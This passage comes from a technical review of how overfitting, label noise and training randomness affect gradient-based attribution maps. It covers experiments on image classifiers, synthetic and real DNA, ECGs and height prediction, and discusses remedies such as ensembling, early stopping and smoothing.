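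Gradients can change abruptly as well as slowly. Fast adversarial training attacks each image with a single step, along the sign of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* compares the direction of this step with that of a more careful ten-step attack. In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, their cosine similarity dropped from 0.82 to 0.00 within 100 batches of 128 images, about a quarter of an epoch, while the accuracy monitored during training hardly moved. After the drop, the gradient no longer indicated which small changes would fool the network. Checkpoints saved every few epochs would show that a gradient map had changed, but not how suddenly.

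### Wrong labels and memorised examples

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients*, come closest to the missing experiment, since they followed input gradients in a network that had fitted wrong labels. Their aim was to find difficult images, not to test explanations. For each image they computed the input gradient of a logit at $K$ checkpoints and averaged it over the colour channels. Writing $S_{t,i}$ for the result at pixel $i$ and checkpoint $t$, and $N$ for the number of pixels, the variance of gradients (VoG) is, apart from a constant factor,

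$$\mathrm{VoG} \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{K}(S_{t,i}-\mu_i)^2, \qquad \mu_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} S_{t,i}$$

They then adjusted the scores for differences between classes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained ResNet-18 networks for 350 epochs and computed gradients every ten. On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 for about 90 epochs.

Images with high scores tended to have cluttered backgrounds or unusual viewpoints, and networks misclassified them more often. In the first three epochs, however, they had lower error rates than the rest, apparently because the network was learning the easy images first. They had the highest error rates in the last three epochs. Late drift therefore seems uneven across images, and its average over a probe set could look low because most of the images are easy.

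In the label-noise experiment, Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the CIFAR training labels and trained until the network made no training errors. The shuffled examples had higher scores on average:

| | Mean VoG, shuffled labels | Mean VoG, other labels | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.75 and 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.71 and 0.46 |

Both differences are statistically significant, but with 50,000 images even a small difference would be. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen shuffled example would score higher than a randomly chosen unshuffled one about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 63% on CIFAR-100, where 50% would mean no difference. The differences are therefore evidence that memorised examples have more variable gradients, but VoG is a poor way to identify individual memorised examples.

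VoG also doesn't measure how much the pattern of an attribution map changes. It uses unnormalised gradients, so an image whose gradient keeps the same pattern but triples in length gets a high score. This can happen because logits often grow late in training. The label-noise scores combine checkpoints from all of training, so a high score could come entirely from the period before the network fitted the image.

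Agarwal and colleagues found that VoG rankings were very similar across networks trained from different random starts. The same images are therefore difficult for each network, but the networks' attribution maps may still differ.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, trained for even longer, 512 epochs, and followed interactions between parts of the input. An interaction is an effect that needs several parts together. In its simplest form, for two parts, it is

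$$I(\{1,2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when the model sees only the parts in $S$. The order of an interaction is the number of parts it involves. For images, they chose ten patches of an early layer's output and estimated interactions among those, since using every pixel would be infeasible.

Across image, text and 3D-shape classifiers, training first removed the complicated interactions present at random initialization, leaving mostly simple ones, and then gradually added higher-order interactions. This second phase began around the time the gap between training and test loss started to widen, although test accuracy was still rising. The match in timing is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because the researchers used the widening gap to mark the start of the second phase.

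They also gave wrong labels to 0.17% of the training examples, about 100 images for MNIST. The networks used interactions of much higher order to classify the mislabelled images than to classify the correctly labelled ones. Higher-order interactions also recurred less often between training and test images, which fits the idea that networks memorise exceptions through details specific to one example. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), a theoretical follow-up, suggests using the order of interactions to monitor overfitting separately for each training example.

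A change in the interactions between features may not show up in an attribution map. Take the functions $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$. Each feature contributes 1 on its own in the sum, while neither contributes anything without the other in the product. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input all give the two features equal attributions in both functions, so the normalised maps are identical. A network could therefore move from simple to complicated interactions during training, perhaps to fit a wrong label, while its map stayed the same.

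The procedure of Agarwal and colleagues could measure drift directly with little modification. One could compute the cosine similarity between consecutive gradient maps after training error reaches zero, separately for images with shuffled labels, images with correct labels and test images, instead of combining all the checkpoints into one score. A checkpoint every ten epochs over 350 epochs already gives 35 maps per image, but few of these may be available for the comparison if the network fits the last wrong labels late in the run.

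## Models with equal test accuracy and different attribution maps

Biologists often train networks on DNA mainly in the hope that attribution maps will reveal motifs, the short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. A network with poor maps is therefore of limited use to them, even if it predicts well. In *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) named benign overfitting as a cause of poor maps. They argue that a flexible network can learn a more complicated function than the task requires without predicting worse, but that the extra complexity can spoil attribution maps, which depend on the function's local behaviour.

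### Synthetic DNA with known motifs

The experiment used synthetic DNA so that the correct attribution map would be known. Each of the 20,000 sequences had 200 letters, random except for inserted motifs. The networks had to classify each sequence as containing either at least three motifs from a core set of five or motifs from a larger background set.

Majdandzic and colleagues trained 390 convolutional networks with different activation functions, normalisation and regularisation. Of these, 327 reached an AUROC of 0.97, where AUROC is the probability that a network scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Among these 327, test performance did not track the signal-to-noise ratio of the attribution maps.

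The signal in this ratio is the average attribution at motif positions, and the noise is the average of the ten highest attributions elsewhere. This standard is strict because a few high background attributions can make the ratio low. Suppose 50 motif positions score 1 each, ten other positions score 2 and the remaining 140 score 0.1. The average motif position then scores more than four times the average background position, but the ratio is only 0.5. Majdandzic and colleagues used the ten worst false positives because a biologist looking for motifs would notice the highest peaks first.

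Real DNA has no answer key, so they also proposed two measures of consistency, on the assumption that real motifs recur across sequences and spurious peaks do not. The first takes the top 10% of positions in each map, slightly extends each highlighted stretch, and counts the six-letter strings inside. If string $w$ has frequency $p_w$ in the highlighted stretches and $q_w$ across all test sequences, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

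$$\sum_w p_w \ln\frac{p_w}{q_w}$$

The measure is zero if the highlighted stretches contain the same mix of strings as the rest of the DNA. A string that makes up 10% of the highlighted DNA but only 0.1% of all the DNA adds 0.46.

The second measure uses the scores themselves. Each position has four, one for each possible letter. The scores are averaged over three neighbouring positions and then centred to sum to zero, so each position can be plotted as a point in three dimensions. The point's direction shows which letters the network favours there. Recurring motifs produce clusters of directions, and the measure compares the distribution of directions with a blurred copy of itself.

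Majdandzic and colleagues found that both measures broadly followed the signal-to-noise ratio. Across their published averages for 26 combinations of regularisation, activation and normalisation, the Spearman correlation with the ratio is 0.40 for the first measure and 0.78 for the second. But the second measure mostly separates networks with exponential activations in the first layer from those with ReLU. Its correlation with the ratio is about zero among the 13 ReLU combinations and 0.45 among the 13 exponential ones. Individual networks may show a closer relationship than these averages, but the measure looks much more useful for choosing between activation functions than between similar networks. A network that has learned only two motifs well may also score higher on consistency than one that has learned all five.

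Majdandzic and colleagues repeated the test on real data, using 26 existing models that predict chromatin accessibility (how open the DNA is to proteins) in 15 human cell lines. The most accurate models did not have the most consistent maps. Two ReLU models had the same average correlation with the measurements, 0.652, but scored 0.28 and 0.15 on the second consistency measure. Judging by eye, they found that more consistent maps showed known motifs more clearly. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic test because there was no complete list of correct positions to check against.

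Neither experiment isolates the effect of interpolation. In the synthetic task, the labels were correct, and Majdandzic and colleagues kept the checkpoint of each network that performed best on validation data. They did not compare maps before and after an exact fit. The networks with clean and noisy maps also differed in architecture and regularisation, which could fully explain the difference between the maps. Testing whether benign overfitting is the cause would require varying only the label noise or the length of training within a single architecture.

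### Regularisation and map quality

In earlier work, Koo, Qian and colleagues (2019) found that deeper networks generalised better on synthetic DNA but had less interpretable attribution maps. Regularisation, random noise in the data and adversarial training improved the maps, especially with small datasets.

Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, again found that good test performance did not guarantee good maps, but found no clear trade-off between the two. Well-tuned conventional regularisation gave good predictions and good maps. It worked about as well as more elaborate techniques such as manifold mixup, which trains a network on blends of its hidden activations for different examples.

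The averages from Majdandzic and colleagues show how much depends on the rest of the network:

| Training method | ReLU | ReLU, batch normalisation | Exponential | Exponential, batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.78 | 1.48 | 1.72 | 2.45 |
| Noise added to inputs | 0.94 | 0.88 | 2.49 | 2.98 |
| Manifold mixup | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.51 | 2.06 |
| Penalty on large weight matrices | 1.57 | 1.36 | 1.78 | 2.04 |
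| Adversarial training | 0.47 | – | 1.15 | – |

The table entries are signal-to-noise ratios. Average AUROC lies between 0.973 and 0.983 in every cell, and among the networks trained with input noise, those with the highest and lowest ratios differ in AUROC by less than 0.005. The exponential activation gave cleaner maps than ReLU in every matched comparison. The effect of regularisation varied. Input noise gave cleaner maps for most networks, but not for the ReLU networks with batch normalisation. Adversarial training gave the worst maps, contrary to Koo and colleagues' earlier finding.

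### Height prediction from half a million variants

Predicting height from genes is a close real-world counterpart to the linear example with 10,000 irrelevant features. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks on more than half a million genetic variants from about 300,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health database. Most of these variants presumably have little or no effect on height.

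To measure recall, they added 400 artificial variants with known links to height, 100 of each of four types, and counted how many ranked in the top 1%. Additive variants have more effect with each copy, dominant variants have their full effect with one copy, and recessive variants need two. Variants of the fourth type formed pairs that affected height only in combination. A random ranking would put about one variant of each type in the top 1%.

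To measure precision, they trained another network on the real variants plus an equal number of decoys, made by shuffling genotypes between participants. If $C$ decoys and $R$ real variants rank near the top, the estimated precision is $1 - C/R$. To measure how much each variant's score varied between networks, they trained ten networks on the real variants alone and divided the standard deviation of each variant's score by its mean.

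| | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive variants recovered | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Dominant variants recovered | 99 | 39 | 99 |
| Recessive variants recovered | 15 | 1 | 24 |
| Interacting variants recovered | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Precision in the top 1% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Precision in the top 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
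| Median relative standard deviation | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Precision fell steeply further down the ranking so, as in the linear example, the top of the list was much more reliable than the map as a whole. But precision here measures association with height, not causation, so a variant that doesn't affect height would still count as a success if people usually inherit it together with one that does.

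Attribution scores varied moderately between networks. If two variants have average scores of 1.0 and 1.2, each with a relative standard deviation of 0.4, and the scores are independent and Gaussian, the weaker variant would outrank the stronger in more than a third of networks. Reynolds and Pan averaged absolute scores over the test participants, so their measure can't detect a variant whose influence changes sign between networks. The maps for individual people could vary more than these averages.

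This instability probably does not depend on an exact fit. Reynolds and Pan switched off half of the hidden units at random during training, used weight decay and kept the epoch with the best validation performance.

### Several explanations of the same model

The input gradient found 99 dominant variants, so the network had learned nearly all of them, but integrated gradients recovered only 39 from the same network. The choice of baseline probably explains the gap. Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype as the baseline, and integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the input's difference from the baseline. Only 10–14% of people carried each dominant variant, so everyone else got a score of exactly zero for it. SmoothGrad's random noise removes these zeros, and recall returned to 99.

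In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) found that few researchers would notice such a gap. Of the 3,575 genomics papers they surveyed using a language model, 86% applied only one interpretation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the results, and most showed only one to three successful examples.

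They then compared five attribution methods on models that predict where transcription factors, proteins that regulate genes, bind to DNA. For every pair of methods, the average Spearman correlation between their maps of the same prediction was below 0.4. The highest Jaccard overlap between any pair's 20 most important positions was 0.49. The methods cannot all be interchangeable, but they may measure different things, as integrated gradients and the input gradient do for height.

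The maps' overlap with known binding sites depended heavily on the protein. In one model, NTv3, the median overlap exceeded 0.5 with every method for CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif. For SP1 it was close to zero, even though the model predicted SP1 binding with 87% accuracy.

Masking the positions that the maps ranked highest also hardly changed the SP1 predictions. Zhou, Huang and Li conclude that none of the methods reliably identified what the model used. Another explanation is that the model relied on a clue spread over the whole sequence. SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, and a model that only measured this richness would not depend on any small set of positions. Comparing the result with masking in random order, as Zhou, Huang and Li recommend, would help show whether any short list of positions could have changed the predictions more.

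### Thirty image classifiers

Woerl and colleagues kept the attribution method fixed and varied the model. They trained 30 ResNet18 networks from different random starts on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, reaching validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image they computed the mean map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel, and defined

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2}$$

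Unlike the ratio for synthetic DNA, this one needs no correct answer and measures only agreement between models. It also has a simple link to cosine similarity. The expected inner product of two independently trained models' maps is $\|\mu\|^2$ and their expected squared length is $\|\mu\|^2 + \|\sigma\|^2$, so their cosine similarity is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1+\mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

For input gradients the average ratio was 0.59, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.26. The models' accuracies were almost the same, but most of each gradient map was specific to one model. Most other methods also had ratios below one:

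| Method, on Imagenette | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

SHAP did worst despite its theoretical foundation. Averaging over 30 models doesn't remove all the noise, so even unrelated maps would have a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{30} = 0.18$. The lowest SHAP result, 0.25 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, is not far above that.

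Grad-CAM's higher ratio is harder to interpret because its scores are never negative, which raises the mean relative to the variation. Maps of independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.73 even though the maps are unrelated. Grad-CAM's coarse maps may well be more reproducible, but a ratio above one doesn't establish that.

Woerl and colleagues trained 20 networks on FashionMNIST for each combination of one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. Wider networks had higher ratios and deeper ones had lower ratios. Adding ReLU or max pooling, both of which make the network nonlinear, caused the largest drop. The result for width is encouraging because, in theory, benign overfitting is more likely in models with many more parameters than examples. Extra parameters do not necessarily make maps less reproducible, though the effect depends on whether they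 add width or depth.

Woerl and colleagues trained another set of networks from the same initial weights to separate the effect of those weights from that of the random order of the data. The ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83, which means that the variance between models, relative to the squared signal, fell by about 30%. The remaining variance came from other randomness in training. The 30% figure may even overstate the role of the initial weights, because any pattern the networks inherited from their shared starting point would count as signal. Fixing the initial weights therefore does not make the maps reproducible, and it may hide some of the uncertainty.

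Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the sources of randomness more systematically, using pools of 100 models that differed only in initial weights, data order or dropout. They compared maps only where two models predicted the same class. On tabular data, different initial weights generally caused the most disagreement about the top features, while on images the effects of the three sources differed less. Models whose predictions varied little did not necessarily have similar maps.

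None of this shows that interpolation caused the variation between image classifiers. Woerl and colleagues used standard labels and compared finished networks, so their experiments measure how much networks vary when they are retrained in the ordinary way. They also got a low ratio, 0.79, with a different optimiser and learning-rate schedule, so the result was probably not specific to their fast training method.

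### Wrong maps or different models

These results could mean either that the attribution maps are inaccurate, or that they are accurate and the models reach the same answers in different ways.

If two models have different input gradients at an image, they must compute different functions near it, because the gradient is an exact derivative. The difference may not matter for realistic inputs, though, and DNA provides a clear case where part of it does not. A network reads each position in a DNA sequence as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for each of the others, so they always add up to 1. If one adds 2 to all four weights at a position and subtracts 2 from the model's constant term, the predictions for all real sequences stay the same, but the gradient at that position might change from $(0.8, 0, 0, 0)$ to $(2.8, 2, 2, 2)$.

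*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) removes this component by subtracting the average of the four values. Both gradients then become $(0.6, -0.2, -0.2, -0.2)$. The correction consistently improved the maps of trained networks on synthetic DNA. Some of the noise in those maps therefore came from how the networks would respond to inputs that cannot exist. Images follow no such exact rule, but they also vary very little in many directions, so gradients for images can contain similar noise.

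A study of electrocardiograms provides evidence for both readings. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, with average AUROCs above 0.95, and tested 12 attribution methods. The average correlation between maps from different training runs ranged from 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad.

But SmoothGrad's maps still resembled the originals after Arends and colleagues replaced all the weights of one network with random values, so part of the method's stability did not come from what the networks had learned. Maps from the plain input gradient and guided backpropagation also still resembled their originals. These results support the first reading, and they mean that high agreement between models can come from the method or the shape of the input.

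Yet SmoothGrad was also best at finding the data points that affected the predictions. When Arends and colleagues disturbed the 30% of each recording that SmoothGrad ranked highest, AUROC fell to about 0.50, no better than chance. When they used Grad-CAM's ranking, AUROC was still 0.92. SmoothGrad's maps were therefore informative about the model even though they failed the randomisation test, while Grad-CAM's maps were a poor guide to the data the predictions depended on.

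The clearest support for the second reading comes from comparing models of different types. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP attributions on 24 tabular datasets, using only cases where the models made the same prediction. In 35% of comparisons, the Spearman correlation between the attributions was below 0.5. Disagreement was mostly between model types, such as decision trees and linear models. A linear model can't represent an interaction between two features, so it has to approximate the effect. A tree and a linear model can still put a case on the same side of a decision threshold while computing quite different scores.

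Networks that differ only in their random seed allow a more direct test. When two such models' maps for an image disagree, one can mask the pixels that the first map ranks highest and run both models on the masked image. If the maps are faithful, the first model's prediction should degrade more than the second's, and the reverse should hold for the second map. If either mask degrades both predictions equally, the maps leave out something the models share. Neither Woerl and colleagues nor Arends and colleagues report this test. Woerl and colleagues did, however, find networks apparently focusing on different features of the same object, mixed with background noise, which suggests that both readings are partly true.

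### Explaining the model or the phenomenon

How much the disagreement between maps matters depends on what they are used for. A hospital checking a diagnostic network before using it needs to know what that network relies on, even if another network with the same accuracy would rely on something else. The map needs to be faithful to the network so that the hospital can see whether it relies on a bad clue.

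The random seed doesn't affect which proteins bind to DNA, so for a biologist looking for an unknown motif, any part of a map that changes with the seed is at best an incomplete account of the biology, even if it describes the network perfectly. Woerl and colleagues therefore treat variation between models as noise, but they stress that it doesn't prove any single map wrong. If one network recognises a dog by its ears and another by its snout, both maps are correct but incomplete. Averaging over many models would show both features, though the average may not describe any one model.

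The signal-to-noise ratio of Majdandzic and colleagues measures success at the biologist's task, because it compares maps with the motifs that determined the labels. A low ratio can mean either that the method misrepresented the network or that the network responded to irrelevant letters. The second explanation holds in the linear example.

Agreement between models does not settle the biologist's question either. If every network learned to detect SP1 binding from high GC content, their maps could agree closely and all miss the binding site.

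## Choosing which trained model to explain, and checking its maps

Researchers usually explain the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Fitting noise barely changes that loss if the predictions stay intact, so this checkpoint may not have the cleanest or most reproducible attribution maps. When the same patterns recur across inputs, consistency measures such as those of Majdandzic and colleagues can help researchers choose between trained networks. Researchers can also combine maps from several models, change how the model is trained, or smooth the maps afterwards.

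### Averaging over epochs

Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, tested whether averaging importance scores over training epochs makes them more stable, a method that needs no extra training runs. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST for 200 epochs and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10 for 100, each from five random starts. At every epoch, they averaged absolute attributions over test images to get one importance score per pixel. They then measured how well the scores agreed between the five runs, using either the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss or the average over all epochs. Averaging over epochs clearly raised the correlation between runs on MNIST, but only slightly on CIFAR-10. Scores were least stable for pixels with weak signals or strong correlations with other pixels.

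Averaging over epochs can remove only what varies between epochs. In the linear example with 10,000 irrelevant features, the late checkpoints all have nearly the same map, so their average contains the same fitted noise. Gyawali and colleagues also included the early epochs, when a network has memorised little, which may account for part of the improvement.

They also checked whether averaging helps to find the right features, using a knockoff test. The test gives every feature $X_j$ a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the label. A network trains on both, and the analyst subtracts the copy's importance score from the original's to get $W_j$. An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below its copy as above it. The number of strongly negative differences therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are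 false. The test selects every feature with $W_j \ge T$, where $T$ is the smallest $t > 0$ that satisfies

$$\frac{\#\{j: W_j \le -t\} + 1}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With $q = 0.2$, as in these experiments, 30 features above $t$ and five below $-t$ just meet the limit, since $(5+1)/30 = 0.2$. On average, at most a fifth of the selected features are false, provided the analyst knows the distribution of the inputs. A network can fit label noise through the copies as easily as through irrelevant originals, so the comparison accounts for fitted noise. The test covers whole datasets, not single predictions, and a selected feature may not cause the label.

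In simulations with 500 features, of which 25 mattered, Gyawali and colleagues compared 90,000 combinations of epoch, network depth and regularisation strength, averaging over 100 simulated datasets. At one signal strength, the results were:

| Source of the importance scores | Share of true features found |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint with the lowest validation loss | 0.527 |
| Average of the 500 checkpoints with the lowest loss | 0.559 |
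| Average of 500 checkpoints sampled by their statistical influence | 0.600 |
| Best single checkpoint, which only someone with the answers could pick | 0.615 |

The usual choice found about 13 of the 25 features, and the best available checkpoint about 15.

Averaging checkpoints indiscriminately can reduce the number of features selected. On protein data from 675 people, with and without Alzheimer's disease, the lowest-loss checkpoint led to 46 selected features and the average of all checkpoints to only eight. Averaging 100 good checkpoints gave 60 or 61, depending on how Gyawali and colleagues chose them. The number of selected features varied widely from epoch to epoch even though the validation loss fell smoothly. Nobody knows which features are truly relevant in these data, so a longer list suggests a more powerful test but doesn't prove that the extra features are correct. This version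 also needs more computation, with 120 training runs to cover fivefold cross-validation and a final fit at each of 20 regularisation strengths.

### Averaging over retrained models

Woerl and colleagues average the maps of networks trained from different random starts. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks raise it about 5.5-fold and 50 about sevenfold. If one network has a ratio of SNR, two independent averages of $n$ maps have a cosine similarity of roughly

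$$\frac{n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1 + n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

For the ResNet18 input gradients, which have a ratio of 0.59, the similarity rises from 0.26 for single networks to 0.8 for averages of about a dozen and 0.9 for averages of 30. Each network in an average requires a complete training run.

Averaging over new random starts doesn't remove noise that every network learns from the same wrong labels. In the linear example, training from zero weights always gives the same map, so averaging 30 copies changes nothing. Training one model on each half of the data and averaging the two helps, because each half has its own label noise. The useful feature's share of the squared gradient rises from 8% to about 22%, but the excess test error also rises, from 0.027 to 0.037.

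An averaged map may not describe any of the models that went into it. If a feature has a gradient of +1 in one network and −1 in another, the average is zero, although both networks use the feature. However, differentiation is linear:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_x f_i(x) = \nabla_x\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f_i(x)\right)$$

The average of several networks' logit gradients is the exact gradient of an ensemble that averages their logits. Someone who deploys that ensemble can use the averaged map to audit it. The equality fails if the analyst takes absolute values or normalises each map before averaging. Likewise, the averaged map for checkpoints from a single run describes an ensemble of those checkpoints, not the final model.

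*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proved that two classifiers can predict the same label everywhere yet have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. For example, a classifier that predicts the sign of $x_1$ gives the same labels as one that outputs $\sin x_2 + 2$ where $x_1$ is positive and $\sin x_2 - 2$ where it is negative, with a steep transition in between. Away from the boundary, the second classifier's gradient is entirely on $x_2$.

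This is an artificial construction, but the attributions of real models also differ. On a small credit dataset, networks that differed only in their random seed shared on average just over one of their five most important features. Even changing a single training example reduced the Spearman correlation between maps to 0.59. Averaging across networks made the maps more alike, and the effect grew with the number of networks.

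The ensembles of Black and colleagues vote on the class and abstain unless the majority is statistically significant at the 5% level. An ensemble of five networks always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of $2 \times 0.5^5 = 6\%$ if each vote is a coin toss. An ensemble of ten needs at least nine votes for one class. On six of the seven datasets, ensembles of ten abstained on 3–6% of inputs when the seeds varied, and no two ensembles gave conflicting predictions. On the credit dataset they abstained on 29%. Abstaining also makes explanations more consistent, since it removes the inputs on which the networks disagree most. But a vote count is constant almost everywhere and has no useful gradient, so the averaged map summarises the individual networks and is not a gradient of the ensemble's decision.

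### Early stopping

Early stopping keeps fitted noise out of attribution maps when the model learns the general pattern well before it fits the wrong labels. Kubo and colleagues' largest network had learned the clean images by about epoch 100, when it had hardly fit the wrong labels. The model in the linear example also learns the useful feature well before it fits the noise, because that feature varies much more than the others. If the feature's variance were 0.1 instead of 1, the model would learn it only about twice as fast as the noise, not eleven times as fast, and no stopping time would separate the two well.

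Theory gives some support for shorter training. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, bound how much an input gradient can depend on a single training example. After $T$ steps of stochastic gradient descent on $n$ examples, with a step size of at most $c/t$ at step $t$, their bound is proportional to

$$\frac{T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}}{n-1}$$

where $\beta$ limits how quickly the loss gradient changes with the parameters. If $\beta c = 1$, training for 100 times as many steps makes the bound ten times larger. But this is an upper limit, and actual maps may change much less. It doesn't identify a good stopping time either.

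Validation loss is also a poor guide, as the linear example showed. A more direct method is to flip a small, known share of the labels in a separate diagnostic run and track when the network starts to fit them. In a grokking task, though, stopping early would select a network that had memorised the training answers but not yet learned the rule.

An analyst auditing a deployed model has to explain the deployed checkpoint, however noisy its maps are. In the linear example, explaining the early model while deploying the late one would hide much of the fitted noise. It would be better to both deploy and explain the early model, which also has a slightly lower test error in this case.

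### Adversarial training and feature-map smoothing

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, changed the training instead of the attribution method. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing block. The block blurs each feature map $A$ with a Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the original:

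$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(G_\sigma(A))$$

They placed it near the start of the network, where it worked best in their tests. For the input gradient, the results were:

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, FashionMNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Sparsity, FashionMNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
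| Sparsity, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Sparsity, Imagenette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Output instability, FashionMNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Output instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Output instability, Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Sparsity is measured with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all the attribution. Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images. Smoothing further improved stability under noise.

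Output instability became worse, however. This measure, from *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022), compares the change in a map $\phi$ with the change in the logits $z$ among nearby inputs $x'$ that have the same predicted class:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

Bhusal and colleagues take the higher values to mean that the maps change while the predictions stay almost the same. Smoothing reversed most of the increase on FashionMNIST and Imagenette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10.

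The measure may exaggerate the problem. Adversarial training makes logits less sensitive to small changes. If the map changes half as much as before and the logits a quarter as much, the ratio doubles even though the explanation has become more stable. The numerator also divides each pixel's change by its score, so pixels with scores near zero can dominate it, and sparse maps have many such pixels.

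Bhusal and colleagues also derive a bound on how much the gradient can change between nearby inputs. It applies to a model $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, whose gradient always points along $w$, so the map's normalised pattern stays the same apart from its sign. The bound therefore limits changes in the map's strength and can't explain why highlighted regions move in a deep network.

To test faithfulness, they removed the highest-ranked pixels, filled the gaps with noisy interpolations from neighbouring pixels and measured how far performance fell. Adversarial training changed the scores little, while smoothing raised the score for the input gradient on Imagenette from 0.13 to 0.19. So the modified training probably made the maps cleaner without making them less faithful. But the models lost a lot of accuracy. Adversarial training also gave some of the worst maps in Majdandzic and colleagues' DNA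 experiment, so its benefits may not carry over to other kinds of data.

In a user study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps on a five-point scale without knowing which model had produced them:

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| The map makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
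| Preferred in a side-by-side comparison | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The participants found the smoothed maps easier to understand. But they could not check whether the maps were faithful, and they gave the lowest trust ratings to maps from the most accurate models. Making maps look better could therefore increase trust in a worse classifier.

### Smoothing the maps

SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients over noisy copies of the input. This average is the exact gradient of a blurred model, $\mathbb{E}_z[f(x+z)]$, where $z$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that adding noise during training also makes the maps less noisy, and that combining the two methods works best.

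Ye and Farnia prove that more smoothing lowers their bound on how much the map depends on the training data, but raises their bound on the map's distance from the original gradient. If $\beta c = 1$, quadrupling $\sigma$ halves the first bound and quadruples the second. They call the distance a loss of "fidelity", but it differs from a loss of faithfulness because the original gradient describes only infinitesimal changes to the input.

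Smoothing made the gradient maps of two ResNet50 networks, trained on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images, more similar, but most of the disagreement remained. With noise equal to 15% of the pixel range, the maps' structural similarity rose from 0.163 to 0.227, and the overlap of their top 500 pixels rose from 0.061 to 0.122. Smoothing slightly reduced the structural similarity of the networks' Grad-CAM maps, from 0.872 to 0.846.

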